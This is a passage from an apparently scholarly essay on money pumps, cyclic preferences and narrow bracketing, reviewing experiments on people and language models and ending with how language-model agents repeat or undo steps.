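The driver's calendar has only 300 days, so the loss doesn't depend on an infinite series of choices. An agent with an orderly ranking of the 301 possible results would have a favourite, or several tied for first. By backward induction it would reach one of them, since it would never have a reason to choose something worse. So when the calendar is finite, an agent that has orderly preferences and knows what each choice will bring never counts as irrational, even under the simpler principle.

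The driver also ends where it began. Gustafsson's principle applies to it once we replace "walking away from every offer an exploiter makes" with "declining every change". Resting every day is the only plan that declines every change, and it would have left the driver in A with all its money. This comparison doesn't depend on whether an exploiter profits. If the tenant's landlord charged her a fee for the early renewal instead of making her fill in forms, he would gain, but her mistake, if it is one, would be the same.

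The table compares the two principles, with the exploiter left out of both.

| Case | Could the agent have had the same thing on better terms? | Could it have kept the same thing for free? |
|---|---|---|
| Three cities, 300 days: ends in A, $300 spent | Yes | Yes |
| Three cities, 299 days: ends in B, $299 spent | Yes, for $2 | No, because it started in A |
| Tenant who renews early | Yes | Yes |
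| Removal firms: starts in A, ends in B, $1 spent | Yes | No |
| Ever better offers: stops after ten | Yes | No |

It seems odd that the driver should count as "exploitable" after 300 days but not after 299, when it has already wasted $297. Gustafsson could answer that one possible situation is enough to show the fault, and the 300-day calendar is such a situation. Another answer is to apply the simpler principle only to finite series. This would count the wasted dollar in the removal firms case as a sign of irrationality, without judging the person who stops after ten of the endless offers to be irrational.

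Limiting the principle to finite cases is reasonable, though it may look like a device for avoiding counterexamples. A finite set of results in an orderly ranking always has a best member, so someone who ends with a souring of another result has missed something she could have settled on. An endless series may have no best member to settle on. The reasoning about the trousers is limited for the same reason. It is sound for finitely many outfits and fails for infinitely many, yet nobody would give it up when dressing for a party.

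Even so, the driver's loss isn't conclusive evidence against its preferences because, unlike the tenant's loss, it depends on the driver's trust in itself after a mistake.

### An agent that cares about the route

The driver has lost $300 only if it doesn't care how it spent the 300 days. If it enjoys driving, 100 circuits may be worth the money, and living in A after the trip isn't a souring of living in A after 300 days at home. Someone who pays to move to the coast every spring and back to town every autumn also returns to the same flat each year with less money. Her preferences aren't cyclic, because she prefers the coast in summer and the town in winter.

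We can tell these cases apart by offering the agent the whole trip as a package on the first morning. An agent that loves driving would pay $300 for the 100 circuits rather than stay at home. The driver in the example wouldn't, because it cares only about where it ends up and how much money it has left.

If we take the appeal to the route too far, it would excuse anything. Gustafsson raised this objection to describing outcomes as finely as we like. Levy reports a similar warning from Broome that the ban on cycles would then be empty, because nobody could violate it.

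Gustafsson therefore proposes the Principle of Individuation by Rational Indifference, which treats two outcomes as the same if and only if rationality requires the agent to be indifferent between getting one for certain and getting the other for certain. A day on the road and a day at home are different outcomes, because an agent may reasonably prefer either. Two outcomes are the same if they differ only in which alternative the agent turned down and nothing else that matters depends on that difference.

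The rule also helps with Maurice, who finds staying at home cowardly when he could be in the mountains. Suppose he prefers mountaineering to the option of staying at home with Rome as the only alternative. He could never face that choice, because if mountaineering is available, Rome isn't the only alternative to staying at home. Gustafsson calls such preferences non-practical, and nobody can build a money pump from them. But he thinks Maurice may reasonably care about being a coward, not about the list of alternatives. If we describe the option as staying at home without being a coward, Maurice could face a choice between that and mountaineering, perhaps because staying at home wouldn't be cowardly if he had climbed the same mountain the year before. If his preferences still form a cycle under this description, a money pump is possible again.

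The coffee drinker seems to cause a problem for the rule. If she cares only about taste, it seems that she must be indifferent between neighbouring amounts of sugar, so one lump would be the same outcome as two, and two the same as three. One lump would then be the same outcome as three, even though she can easily taste the difference. Gustafsson answers that she can distinguish one lump from two indirectly, by comparing each with three, because one lump tastes noticeably different from three and two lumps don't. The self-torturer could use the same method to distinguish neighbouring settings on his dial.

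More seriously, the rule requires a view about what it is rational to care about. Gustafsson accepts that this departs from a purely formal decision theory, which would take any preferences as given. He uses the rule to exclude a preference for not being money pumped, and someone who rejects that judgement can describe the outcomes so that the agent avoids the loss. Enjoying a drive is an easier case, because few people would call it irrational. So before we call a round trip a loss, we have to know what the agent wanted from it and whether that was a reasonable thing to want.

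### Why rarity matters only for prediction

Gustafsson holds that one possible money pump is enough to show that a set of preferences is irrational. On this view, which he calls the Principle of Preferential Invulnerability, it doesn't matter how rare money pumps are or whether anyone ever faces one. He also says that his argument isn't meant to show that cyclic preferences are likely to have bad effects.

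Someone who wants to predict an agent's losses needs to know how often these situations arise. Suppose two agents have the driver's preferences. Over ten years, one can drive on only three days and wastes $3, while the other can drive every day and wastes about $3,650. By Gustafsson's standard they are equally irrational, but the second agent loses more than a thousand times as much.

The agent that loses every day also has more chances to notice the pattern and change its preferences or the way it chooses. Cycles may therefore last longest in agents that seldom face choices where cycles lose them money. An agent that has never lost money this way may have orderly preferences, or it may never have faced choices that could lead to such a loss.

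## Whether people and language models have cyclic preferences

An absence of losses is little evidence against cyclic preferences, so psychologists and economists look for cycles in people's and language models' choices. They offer a few options two at a time and check whether the choices form a cycle. The results are hard to interpret because people and language models often answer the same question differently when asked again.

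### People choosing between gambles

The classic early experiment is in Amos Tversky's *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969). Tversky offered people pairs of gambles in which a better chance of winning came with a smaller prize. In a simplified version with six gambles, the first gives a 30% chance of $5. Each later one raises the chance by three percentage points and lowers the prize by 20 cents, so the last gives a 45% chance of $4. Someone who thinks a three-point difference is too small to matter will take the larger prize in every neighbouring pair. But the first and last gambles differ by 15 points, which is hard to overlook, so she may well prefer the last to the first.

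Tversky found that some participants made cyclic choices. They seem to have ignored a small difference between options in one respect and decided by the other. Voorhoeve and Binmore blame the same shortcut for the self-torturer's trouble.

Psychologists have since disputed how many of these cycles reflect real preferences. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011) argued that much of the apparent intransitivity is ordinary variation, and that people whose rankings change but stay consistent could have produced most of the data. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) report in *Do large language models rank moral values?* that later researchers who allowed for variable choices also found transitivity in people, in other animals and, most recently, in people's moral judgments.

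### How random choice can look like a cycle

Suppose someone doesn't care which of three options she gets and tosses a coin to choose between each pair. The three tosses can come out in eight ways, and two of these are cycles, so she appears to have cyclic preferences a quarter of the time. A weak ranking barely lowers this rate. If she chooses A over B 55% of the time, B over C 55% of the time and A over C 60% of the time, her choices form a cycle in about 24% of rounds.

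Asking a person to choose between the same pairs of options many times shows which option she usually picks in each pair. Even if these majority choices form a stable cycle, she may not have cyclic preferences. Suppose that each day she is equally likely to rank the options A over B over C, B over C over A, or C over A over B. She would then choose A over B, B over C and C over A two thirds of the time each, although her ranking was consistent every day.

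Such changes of mind can explain only some cyclic choices. A consistent ranking can agree with at most two of the three steps in a circle, so if someone switches between consistent rankings, the rates at which they take the three steps can't add up to more than 200%. The table applies this test to three patterns of choice and compares it with a looser test, which requires only that some single ranking agree with at least half of the choices in every pair.

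| A over B | B over C | C over A | Fits one ranking at least half the time | Fits a mixture of rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 60% | No | Yes |
| 70% | 70% | 70% | No | No |
| 100% | 100% | 50% | Yes | No |

Wasson and colleagues use the last pattern to show that the two tests are independent. The pattern also shows that an agent can pass the looser test, here with the ranking A, B, C, even though its choices form a complete cycle in half of all rounds.

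### What a cycle in purchases costs

Purchases can also reveal cyclic preferences. If a shopper buys one basket of goods when another would have cost less, she presumably prefers the one she bought. In 2011 the economist Federico Echenique and colleagues proposed the money pump index, which measures how much a trader could earn from a cycle in these preferences, as a share of what the shopper spent.

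*Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index* (Kader, 2026) gives an example with three purchases. Suppose a shopper bought basket 1 in week 1, basket 2 in week 2 and basket 3 in week 3. The table shows the cost of each basket at each week's prices.

| | Basket 1 | Basket 2 | Basket 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | $11 (bought) | $8 | $15 |
| Week 2 | $7 | $9 (bought) | $8 |
| Week 3 | $12 | $13 | $15 (bought) |

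In week 1 she bought basket 1, though basket 2 was cheaper. In week 2 she bought basket 2, though basket 3 was cheaper, and in week 3 she bought basket 3, though basket 1 was cheaper. Her purchases therefore form a cycle. She spent $35 in all. If she had bought basket 2 first, then basket 3, then basket 1, the same goods would have cost $28. The index for this cycle is the $7 difference divided by $35, or 0.20.

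Her purchases also contain two shorter cycles. Swapping baskets 1 and 2 between the first two weeks would have saved $5 out of $20, or 0.25. Swapping baskets 2 and 3 between the last two weeks would have saved $3 out of $24, or 0.125. The average for all three cycles is about 0.19.

The trader in this story would buy the baskets in the cheaper order and sell them to her in the order she wants. But she loses the $7 whether or not the trader exists, because she paid the shop's prices. Lanier, Polisson and Quah (2026) prove more generally, in *Revealed preference with optimal transport*, that the most a trader could take from a shopper equals the least she must have overpaid, whatever her tastes, as long as the value she gets from her purchases adds up over time.

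That condition matters because someone who needs basket 1 in the first week, perhaps for guests, hasn't wasted anything by buying it then. She may also have had no way of knowing next week's prices. Lanier and colleagues themselves consider shoppers who have orderly preferences but overpay because they act on outdated prices.

Kader applies the index to shop-scanner records of 396 households whose purchases contain cycles. Averaging over every cycle in such records would take a huge amount of computation, since 25 purchases allow more than a trillion possible cycles of length ten alone. Kader instead estimates the average from random samples of cycles, and the result is close to the average for cycles of up to four purchases. Apparent cycles occur in everyday shopping, but it is less clear how many come from cyclic preferences, because the records don't show what each household needed that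 week or which prices it had noticed.

### Language models choosing between pairs

Researchers can ask a language model the same question many times without it remembering its earlier answers. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues repeatedly asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes, showing the pairs in both orders. The outcomes came from a set of 500 short descriptions, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty. They then estimated how often a model's preferences among three outcomes would form a cycle. The rate fell sharply as models became more capable, to below 1% in the largest.

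This is far below the 25% that coin tosses would produce. But some of the comparisons are easy, such as a kayak against an asteroid devastating the Earth. Cycles are more likely among options of similar value, and a broad list contains relatively few groups of options that close in value.

Language models that judge other models' answers give better evidence about choices between nearly equal options. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had two older OpenAI models make pairwise comparisons of three systems' answers to the same instruction. GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts violated transitivity on 4.0% of instructions when the systems differed clearly in quality and on 8.5% when they were about equally good. The weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo's verdicts did so on 21% to 23% of instructions however close the systems were in quality, which is not much better than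 tossing coins. Xu and colleagues suspect that it couldn't tell good answers from bad ones and that its verdicts mostly reflected its biases. When they averaged GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts over all the instructions, no cycles remained among the systems.

Financial choices also produce few cycles. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked twelve models to choose between portfolios with different returns and risks. Whenever a model's first two choices implied a ranking of three portfolios, they checked whether the third choice agreed. It did so 86% of the time for Claude 4.5 Haiku and at least 95% of the time for the other eleven models. Random choices would have agreed half the time. An earlier study, *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (2025), tested ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and 3 with experiments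 designed for people. The models' choices were mostly transitive, and violations occurred only in versions trained to chat or follow instructions.

### Moral choices

The results are much less tidy when the options are moral wrongs. Wasson and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast, on short descriptions of people violating seven moral principles, such as fairness, loyalty and care for others' physical well-being. Each set of descriptions contained one violation of each principle, and the model had to say which violation was worse in each of the 21 possible pairs. There were six sets of differing severity, and each model saw every set in two orders, which gave 60 sets of answers.

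In 36 of the 60 sets, a single ranking predicted the choice with at least 50% probability in every pair. Only 8 sets had a ranking that reached 90% in every pair, and 6 of those came from GPT-5.2. A mixture of consistent rankings could explain just 13 sets.

Passing 36 sets is a better result than it sounds, because a single cycle among any three of the seven descriptions is enough to fail a set. Coin tosses for the 21 pairs would produce a consistent ranking only about once in 416 attempts. The test also counts a 51% leaning as a preference, so some of the 24 failures may come from near-ties. But near-ties can't explain why so few sets fit a mixture of rankings, because such a mixture can always produce slight leanings. Sampling error can't explain it either, because Wasson and colleagues read the probabilities directly from the models instead of estimating them from repeated answers.

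Showing each pair in reverse order changed the ranking, or the particular cycles, in 26 of the 30 comparisons. In one set, Grok ranked the violation of physical care as the worst of the seven in one order and the second least bad in the other. Yet when Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers over all 12 sets, four of the five models passed both the half-the-time test and the mixture test, with nearly the same ranking. Gemini 2.5 Flash's averaged answers passed the mixture test, although its answers failed that test in every individual set.

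The other studies, by Mazeika, Xu, Buchanan and their colleagues, all averaged over the two orders of the options before looking for cycles. That is reasonable for measuring what a model values apart from the layout of the question. But an agent at work usually sees the options in only one order, so its actual choices could contain more cycles than the averages suggest.

### One ranking or several

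Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, think models' inconsistent answers often come from switching between rankings that are each consistent. They gave seven open-weight models four tasks with 50 items each. In two tasks, the models gave opinions on which joke is funnier and which person a runaway car should hit. In the other two, they answered factual questions about which city is larger and which isotope has the longer half-life.

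They first tested whether each model could be following one ranking with random noise. Such a model, if it usually chooses A over B and B over C, should choose A over C at least as often as it makes either of those choices. Nearly every model failed on nearly every task, even when the wording and order of the question stayed fixed. But a model can fail this test without having cyclic preferences. For example, a model fails if it chooses A over B and B over C 80% of the time but A over C only 70% of the time, even though it still usually chooses A over C.

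Some models had real preference cycles. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b usually chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

Chawla and colleagues then fitted a mixture of up to five rankings and used it to predict answers about pairs they had held back. In most cases it predicted at least as well as a single ranking. For the runaway car, fitting Gemma 4 31B's answers took only one ranking, while fitting DeepSeek-R1 14B's took nearly five. Human answers to the same dilemmas took between two and three, but these came from many people, so they don't show that any one person switches between rankings.

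The factual tasks show that some cycles have nothing to do with preferences. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver, the 19th largest city in the United States, third in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one. Groups of three cities that included Denver failed the test more than twice as often as the average group. A model this inconsistent about Denver's size could make cyclic choices while pursuing a consistent goal, such as moving to the largest city.

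### Whether models have preferential gaps

A forced choice between A and B can't reveal a preferential gap, because the model has to pick one whether or not it has a gap. Mazeika and colleagues measured "completeness" by how decisively a model chose, and found that larger models were more decisive. But an indifferent agent is also undecided, even though its preferences are complete. Buchanan and Foster used "completeness" to mean how reliably a model answers with one of the permitted letters.

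When models have no clear favourite, they often pick by position. Buchanan and Foster offered each model two identical portfolios, and several models, including Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemma 4 31B, put nearly all their probability on the same answer letter every time. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as expressing indifference. They point out that a single scale of value predicts models' choices better if such answers count as ties.

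A gap between two options would also lead a model to pick by position. As with people, slightly improving one option would help to distinguish a gap from indifference. But a model that still picked by position might just have overlooked the improvement, so we would also have to check that it always chose the improved option over the original.

Another approach is to let models decline to choose. *Mind the Gap* (2026) adds the answers "Equal" and "Depends" to a set of moral dilemmas, which separates a tie from an inability to decide. But models may not use such an answer when they should. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) gives models an incomplete ranking and asks them to compare options that it leaves unranked. Two models almost never gave the correct answer, "can't decide", although they answered every matching question correctly when the ranking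 determined the answer. The question supplied the ranking, so the results are little evidence of the models' own preferences, but they are a reason not to treat a definite answer as proof of a definite preference.

### From single answers to a series of choices

A model's answers about pairs of options are good evidence of what it would choose if it were offered each pair on its own. But whether it would lose money over a series of choices also depends on much that these answers don't show.

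Suppose the driver in the three cities has the rankings of the three groups of voters and chooses myopically. A driver that draws a ranking at random each morning will want to move on two days out of three, wherever it is, and will spend about $200 over the 300 days. A driver that keeps its first draw will spend at most $2. If each pair were tested separately, with a fresh draw each time, both drivers would give the same answers with the same frequencies. So even if Chawla and colleagues are right that a model holds several rankings, its losses depend on how often it switches between them during a task.

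The habit of picking by position could matter just as much. Suppose a model has the same preferences about law and poetry as the graduate, and picks the first option listed when it is torn. If the yearly offer always lists changing careers first, the model will change 40 times and spend $2,000. If the offer always lists staying first, the model will spend nothing. A test that averaged over both orders would record the same even split between changing and staying in either case.

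In *Revealed Rationality* (2026), Andrews reports that Chadwick and colleagues (2025) found that a trader could exploit models' intransitive preferences through a sequence of trades. If the trader put each offer to the model in a new conversation, the model's answers about pairs would be a good guide to which offers it accepted. Within one conversation, the model could see what it had already paid and might refuse to go on, as Mr. S. does when he realizes what is happening. It might also work out the whole series of offers before accepting any. Buchanan and Foster gave their models no chance to do either, because they asked each question in a separate session and took a single letter as the answer.

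Deliberation may also change the preferences a test finds. Wasson and colleagues turned off reasoning in all five models because they needed the probabilities of an immediate answer. Andrews cites other work in which models violated the standard axioms of rational choice much less often when they could reason at length first.

Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether the preferences they inferred from answers about pairs of options held in other settings. When they placed their questions inside long records of software work, the preferences of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini hardly changed, which suggests that a long context alone doesn't disturb them. In another test, they asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option ranked highest by their answers about pairs a little more than 60% of the time.

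## Whether people combine their choices or take them one at a time

Even someone with perfectly orderly preferences, with no cycles, who knows everything on offer can end up with less than she could have had if she makes two decisions separately when only their combined result matters. Economists call deciding separately in this way narrow bracketing. A broad bracketer compares all the combinations.

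### The Tversky–Kahneman pair

In 1981 Tversky and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman asked people to imagine that they faced two decisions at once, and to look at both before answering:

- Choose between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of gaining $1,000.
- Choose between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000.

Only 16% gambled on the gain, but 87% gambled on the loss, and 73% chose both the sure gain and the risky loss. The table shows the results added together.

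| Combination | 25% chance | 75% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Sure gain and risky loss | $240 gained | $760 lost |
| Risky gain and sure loss | $250 gained | $750 lost |

The popular combination is $10 worse than the other at the same odds. If a single spin of a wheel decided the gamble in either case, the popular combination would be a souring of the other, because it would leave people $10 worse off whatever the result. When Tversky and Kahneman offered the two combined gambles directly, everyone chose the better one.

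Neither popular choice is strange by itself. Many people prefer a sure gain to a gamble, but would rather gamble than accept a sure loss. Such a person can rank all these options from best to worst without a cycle. Her mistake is to apply that ranking to each decision separately instead of to the two combined. She makes it even though she can see both decisions on the same page, so it isn't a failure to look ahead.

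### Which attitudes to risk are safe

Rabin and Weizsäcker (2009), in *Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices*, proved that almost any attitude to risk can lead a narrow bracketer to make this mistake. Their proof uses the risk premium, which is the average result of a gamble minus the sure amount the person considers just as good.

The risky loss in Tversky and Kahneman's pair is the risky gain with $1,000 subtracted from every result. Suppose someone considers the risky gain as good as a sure $230, which is $20 below its average of $250. She considers the risky loss as good as losing $700 for certain, which is $50 better than its average loss of $750. Her risk premium is $20 for the risky gain and minus $50 for the risky loss, a difference of $70.

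Now suppose she can have $231 instead of the risky gain, and a certain loss of $701 instead of the risky one. She takes the $231 and gambles on the loss, so she will gain $231 or lose $769. The opposite choices would have given her a gain of $299 or a loss of $701 at the same odds, each $68 better than the matching outcome of her own choices.

We can build such a pair whenever adding or subtracting a fixed amount changes someone's risk premium for a gamble. This is true even if she always dislikes risk, but dislikes it a little more when she has less money.

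A narrow bracketer is safe from these pairs only if her premium never changes, a property economists call constant absolute risk aversion. For example, she might value a gain of x dollars at 1 − e^(−rx), where a larger r means a stronger dislike of risk. If another choice adds w dollars to every result, it multiplies each e^(−rx) by the same number, e^(−rw), so her ranking of the gambles stays the same. She can also ignore an unrelated gamble, because it too multiplies them all by one number. Few people are like this, since they would have to want the same compensation for risking $1,000 whether they had $2,000 or $2 million.

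A person who takes her choices one at a time, called a narrow bracketer, can lose if two gambles depend on the same event. Suppose she can choose between $48 and a bet that pays $100 if a coin lands heads, and also between $48 and a bet that pays $100 if the same toss lands tails. If she is cautious enough to take the $48 both times, she gets $96, although the two bets together would have paid $100 for certain. Rabin and Weizsäcker connect such cases with a classic theorem about Dutch books, which implies that a narrow bracketer can be sure of avoiding these losses only if she is indifferent to risk.

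Someone who considers the total outcome of her choices can still lose if she also gives some weight to each choice separately. Rabin and Weizsäcker prove that if her attitude to risk varies, she will choose a dominated combination in some pair of decisions, however small that weight is.

They also repeated Tversky and Kahneman's experiment with 190 people, mostly students, in a London laboratory, and included it in a survey of the general US population. The small stakes were the original amounts divided by 100, in pounds, so the mistake cost 10 pence. Some participants instead chose from a single list of the four combinations, with the results already added up.

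| Setting | Chose the worse combination in two separate decisions | Chose it from the list |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, small real stakes | 28% | 0% |
| Laboratory, small imaginary stakes | 34% | Not tested |
| Laboratory, large imaginary stakes | 54% | Not tested |
| US survey, large imaginary stakes | 66% | 6% |

The 28% is well below the 60% that Tversky and Kahneman found with small real stakes, but the effect of the list is clear. The survey also included three new pairs of decisions, in which 40% to 50% of people chose a combination that was $50 or $75 worse on average. For one of these pairs, 29% chose the worse combination even from the list. Narrow bracketing can't explain that, and Rabin and Weizsäcker say they have no good explanation.

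Assuming that everyone in the survey had the same attitude to risk, the researchers estimated that 89% bracketed narrowly. Without that strong assumption, they compared two groups who faced the same decisions presented differently, and calculated that broad bracketers could have made at most a third of the choices. They also estimated that a single well-chosen pair of decisions could cost a typical respondent $183.40. People who were good at mathematics were not significantly more likely to combine their choices.

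### How many people bracket narrowly

Tversky and Kahneman's pair of choices can show that someone doesn't bracket broadly, but not that she brackets narrowly. Someone who takes both gambles, for instance, may just like risk. In *Revealing choice bracketing*, Ellis and Freeman (2024) designed experiments whose results could count against either description.

In one experiment, participants bought imaginary apples and oranges, and the total number of each determined their pay. A mixture of fruit paid more than the same number of one kind. The pay in dollars was 0.4 × (√apples + √oranges)², and participants had a table so they didn't need to calculate it.

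One decision had two parts, which we can think of as two shops. Participants had 8 tokens to spend in the first shop, where an apple cost 2 tokens and an orange cost 1, and 24 tokens to spend in the second, where either fruit cost 2. A narrow bracketer finds the best basket in each shop separately. She buys 1 apple and 6 oranges in the first and 6 of each in the second, so she ends up with 7 apples and 12 oranges and earns $14.93. A broad bracketer buys only oranges in the first shop, where they are cheaper, and 10 apples and 2 oranges in the second. She ends up with 10 of each and earns $16.

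The narrow bracketer's result is dominated even if we ignore the pay formula. If she had bought 8 oranges in the first shop, then 7 apples and 5 oranges in the second, she would have had the same 7 apples and one more orange.

In the other two experiments, participants divided money between two risky assets or between two strangers. Ellis and Freeman repeated some parts in different decisions, because a narrow bracketer should make the same choice in a part regardless of the other parts of the decision. In one such comparison, 54 of the 99 participants in the risk experiment made exactly the same choice both times.

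They then matched each person to the description that best fitted that person's choices, giving more credit to descriptions that ruled out more of the possible answers. The intermediate description covers people who care partly about the total and partly about each part alone.

| Experiment | Participants | Narrow | Broad | In between | Unclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky assets | 99 | 78% | 2% | 7% | 13% |
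| Sharing between strangers | 102 | 75% | 10% | 6% | 9% |
| Shopping | 101 | 67% | 27% | 5% | 1% |

Across all three experiments, 74% of participants were narrow bracketers, 13% were broad bracketers and 6% were in between. Participants were classified by the rule that best fit their choices, so a narrow bracketer may not have followed the narrow rule perfectly. Under a stricter test that allowed only small errors, 40% to 43% of participants were consistent with narrow bracketing.

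The participants were students at two Canadian laboratories, but Ellis and Freeman found even fewer broad bracketers when they ran a version of the risk experiment online with 200 people. They told some to examine both parts before choosing, and showed some of them both parts side by side. Neither change had a clear effect, and only two of the 200 bracketed broadly.

Not looking at the other part explains only some of this narrow bracketing. Among the online participants who had to click to see each part, 28 looked at both parts before making their final choices in both two-part decisions, and 21 of them still bracketed narrowly. In an online version of the shopping experiment, 16 people used a calculator to work out the pay for a basket that they could get only by combining both parts, but only three of them bracketed broadly. So people can still fail to use what they know when they know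 everything on offer, which Gustafsson requires before he blames an agent for a loss.

### How people plan a series of choices

When choices come one after another, people can leave out even more. They may consider what is coming but ignore what has already happened, or do the reverse. Several experiments have studied how people plan, using preferences that change predictably as a decision unfolds.

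For example, someone may prefer a sure $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000, but prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. This pattern is called the common ratio effect, because the chances in the second comparison are a quarter of those in the first. Suppose she has a 25% chance of reaching the choice between the sure $3,000 and the gamble. She would plan to gamble, because that gives her a 20% chance of $4,000 overall instead of a 25% chance of $3,000. But if she reaches the choice, she will prefer the sure $3,000. A resolute chooser gambles as planned, while a naive chooser abandons her plan and takes the $3,000. A sophisticated chooser knows from the start that she will take the $3,000.

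Cubitt, Starmer and Sugden (1998), in *Dynamic Choice and the Common Ratio Effect*, used real money to test four principles that bear on such cases. They found violations of timing independence, the principle that people should choose the same way whether they commit themselves before a chance event or decide after it. Resolute choosers would satisfy this principle, so some participants can't have been resolute. But naive and sophisticated choosers both violate it, so we can't tell from the violations whether people foresaw their change of mind.

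Hey and Panaccione (2009), in *Myopic, Naive, Resolute or Sophisticated?*, tried to tell all four types apart. They gave 71 people in Rome 27 problems each. In each problem, a participant divided €40 between left and right, knowing the chances of each. The computer picked a side at random, and the participant lost whatever was on the other side. She then divided what remained the same way, and the computer made a second random pick. At the end, she received her winnings from one randomly chosen problem.

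The table shows what each type would do in one problem if they were fairly cautious and gave too much weight to small chances of the better results. Left has a 60% chance of coming up in the first round and, if it does, a 70% chance in the second.

| Type | Puts on left in round 1 | If left comes up, puts on left in round 2 | Puts on right in round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | €20.00 | €11.04 | €8.96 |
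| Naive | €27.25 | €15.05 | €12.20 |
| Resolute | €27.25 | €20.88 | €6.37 |
| Sophisticated | €21.10 | €11.65 | €9.45 |

The naive and resolute choosers begin with the same plan, but only the resolute chooser keeps to it.

The resolute description fitted 39 participants best (55%), the sophisticated 16 (23%), the naive 9 (13%) and the myopic 7 (10%). The published version, *Dynamic decision making. What do people do?* (2011), also reports a resolute majority and few naive or myopic choosers.

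Many of these classifications are uncertain. One type fitted significantly better than all the others for only 36 of the 71 participants, and 61% of those 36 were resolute. About half of the 71 had preferences close to standard expected utility, which doesn't change as a decision unfolds, so people of different types would choose very similarly. Among the 35 whose preferences were further from expected utility, the resolute type fitted 24 best. In simulations with one set of typical preferences, the method mistook a myopic chooser for a resolute one 12% of the time.

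In an earlier experiment by Hey and Gianna Lotito, most participants were naive or resolute, with naive participants slightly more common, and very few were sophisticated. The share of resolute choosers differed between the two experiments, but sophisticated choosers were a minority in both.

This affects who would lose money in the pumps. If sophisticated choice is uncommon, few people with cyclic preferences would use the backward induction that lets an agent escape the standard pump but leads her to pay in the Upfront Money Pump. A resolute person could avoid both losses if she had a plan to keep to.

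The resolute majority in Rome is only weak evidence that people could do this. The participants had orderly preferences at the start, so they had a best plan, which an agent with cyclic preferences lacks. They also might have had to keep to that plan for only about a minute, since the software made them wait 45 seconds before confirming their first choice and 15 seconds before confirming their second. Rabinowicz points out that resolve usually weakens over longer periods.

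Differences between the tasks may explain why Ellis and Freeman found so many narrow bracketers when Hey and Panaccione found so few myopic choosers. In Hey and Panaccione's experiment in Rome, participants divided in the second round whatever money they had left from the first, so the connection was hard to miss. In Ellis and Freeman's shopping experiment, each shop had its own tokens and prices, so a participant could solve each part without noticing its connection to the others. People may plan well within what they see as one problem and still fail to connect problems they see as separate.

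### Bracketing as a way to save effort

Comparing every combination quickly becomes impractical. Someone with ten yes-or-no decisions has 1,024 combinations to compare, and someone with twenty has more than a million. If she takes the twenty decisions one at a time, she considers only 40 options. Backward induction avoids listing every possible plan, but Hey and Panaccione note that it is still demanding.

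Camara (2021), in *Computationally Tractable Choice*, gives a mathematical version of this defence. If someone's choices satisfy the axioms of expected utility and don't require solving problems that computer scientists believe are fundamentally hard, those choices look the same as some form of choice bracketing. Camara also shows that a person with limited computing power can be objectively better off using shortcuts that would seem irrational to an observer.

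In an early draft, Ellis and Freeman suggest that the lack of intermediate cases is evidence that people use a simple rule. If people merely gave the total too little weight, we might expect them to combine their choices to many different degrees. Instead, most seem either to combine their choices or to take them one at a time.

The possible savings in the experiments were also small. In the shopping experiment, narrow bracketers lost an average of $1.41 in one two-part decision and $1.67 in the other, while broad bracketers lost $0.29 and $0.11. Participants were paid for only one of five decisions, so combining the parts in both decisions was worth about 54 cents in total on average. Some people might reasonably decide this wasn't worth the trouble.

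The defence is less convincing for Tversky and Kahneman's pair, which has only four combinations and needs only simple addition. It also doesn't explain why the participants who looked at both parts so often failed to combine them. People may not be able to tell whether combining two choices is worth the effort until they have done it. Taking decisions one at a time could then be a sensible general rule and still lead to an avoidable loss in an easy case.

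How much people lose in ordinary life is unclear. Rabin and Weizsäcker note that everyday decisions usually arrive further apart than those in their experiments, which should make them harder to combine. Someone who faces enough varied decisions gets a dominated result overall if even one pair of their choices is dominated. But Rabin and Weizsäcker didn't investigate how often such pairs arise outside the laboratory.

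People can also combine only some of their choices. Ke and Zhang (2026), in *Decision Making Under Multidimensional Risk*, study someone who sorts her sources of income into groups, considers the risks within each group together, and then adds up her valuations of the groups. They show that larger groups make it easier to avoid dominated results. For example, an investor who considers all her shares together but her pension separately can notice when two shares carry the same risk, though she may miss a risk that they share with the pension.

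## Why language-model agents loop, reverse and undo their work

People often make separate decisions whose results combine, and an agent built on a language model has to, because it works one step at a time. *TrajMark* (2026) describes the cycle for a coding agent, which edits software. The agent looks at the state of the project, gets the next decision from the model, runs a tool such as an editor or a test, and records the action and its result. It repeats this cycle, sometimes hundreds of times.

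The model doesn't change between steps, so one decision can affect the next only through the record of earlier steps and the files the agent has altered. If the agent decides at step 10 to keep its data in a database, that decision affects step 50 only if the model can still see it in the record or the code, and follows it. Most systems also pick the model's words partly at random, so the same record can lead to different decisions.

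An agent that asks only which next action looks best chooses myopically. One that writes a plan but replans whenever it rereads the record is close to a naive chooser. To be resolute, it would have to find its earlier plan in the record and keep to it even when a new plan would look better. An agent also needs the record to follow Thornley's policy of never taking an option worse than one it already turned down, because it has to know what it turned down.

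### How often agents repeat or undo steps

In 2025, researchers at UC Berkeley published MAST, a catalogue of the ways teams of language-model agents fail. Meiklejohn (2026), in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4*, reports that MAST draws on more than 1,600 records of runs from seven systems, which failed on 41% to 87% of their tasks. Step repetition was the most common of the 14 kinds of failure, at 15.7%. Not recognizing when to stop came to 12.4%. All seven systems ran on models from 2025 or earlier.

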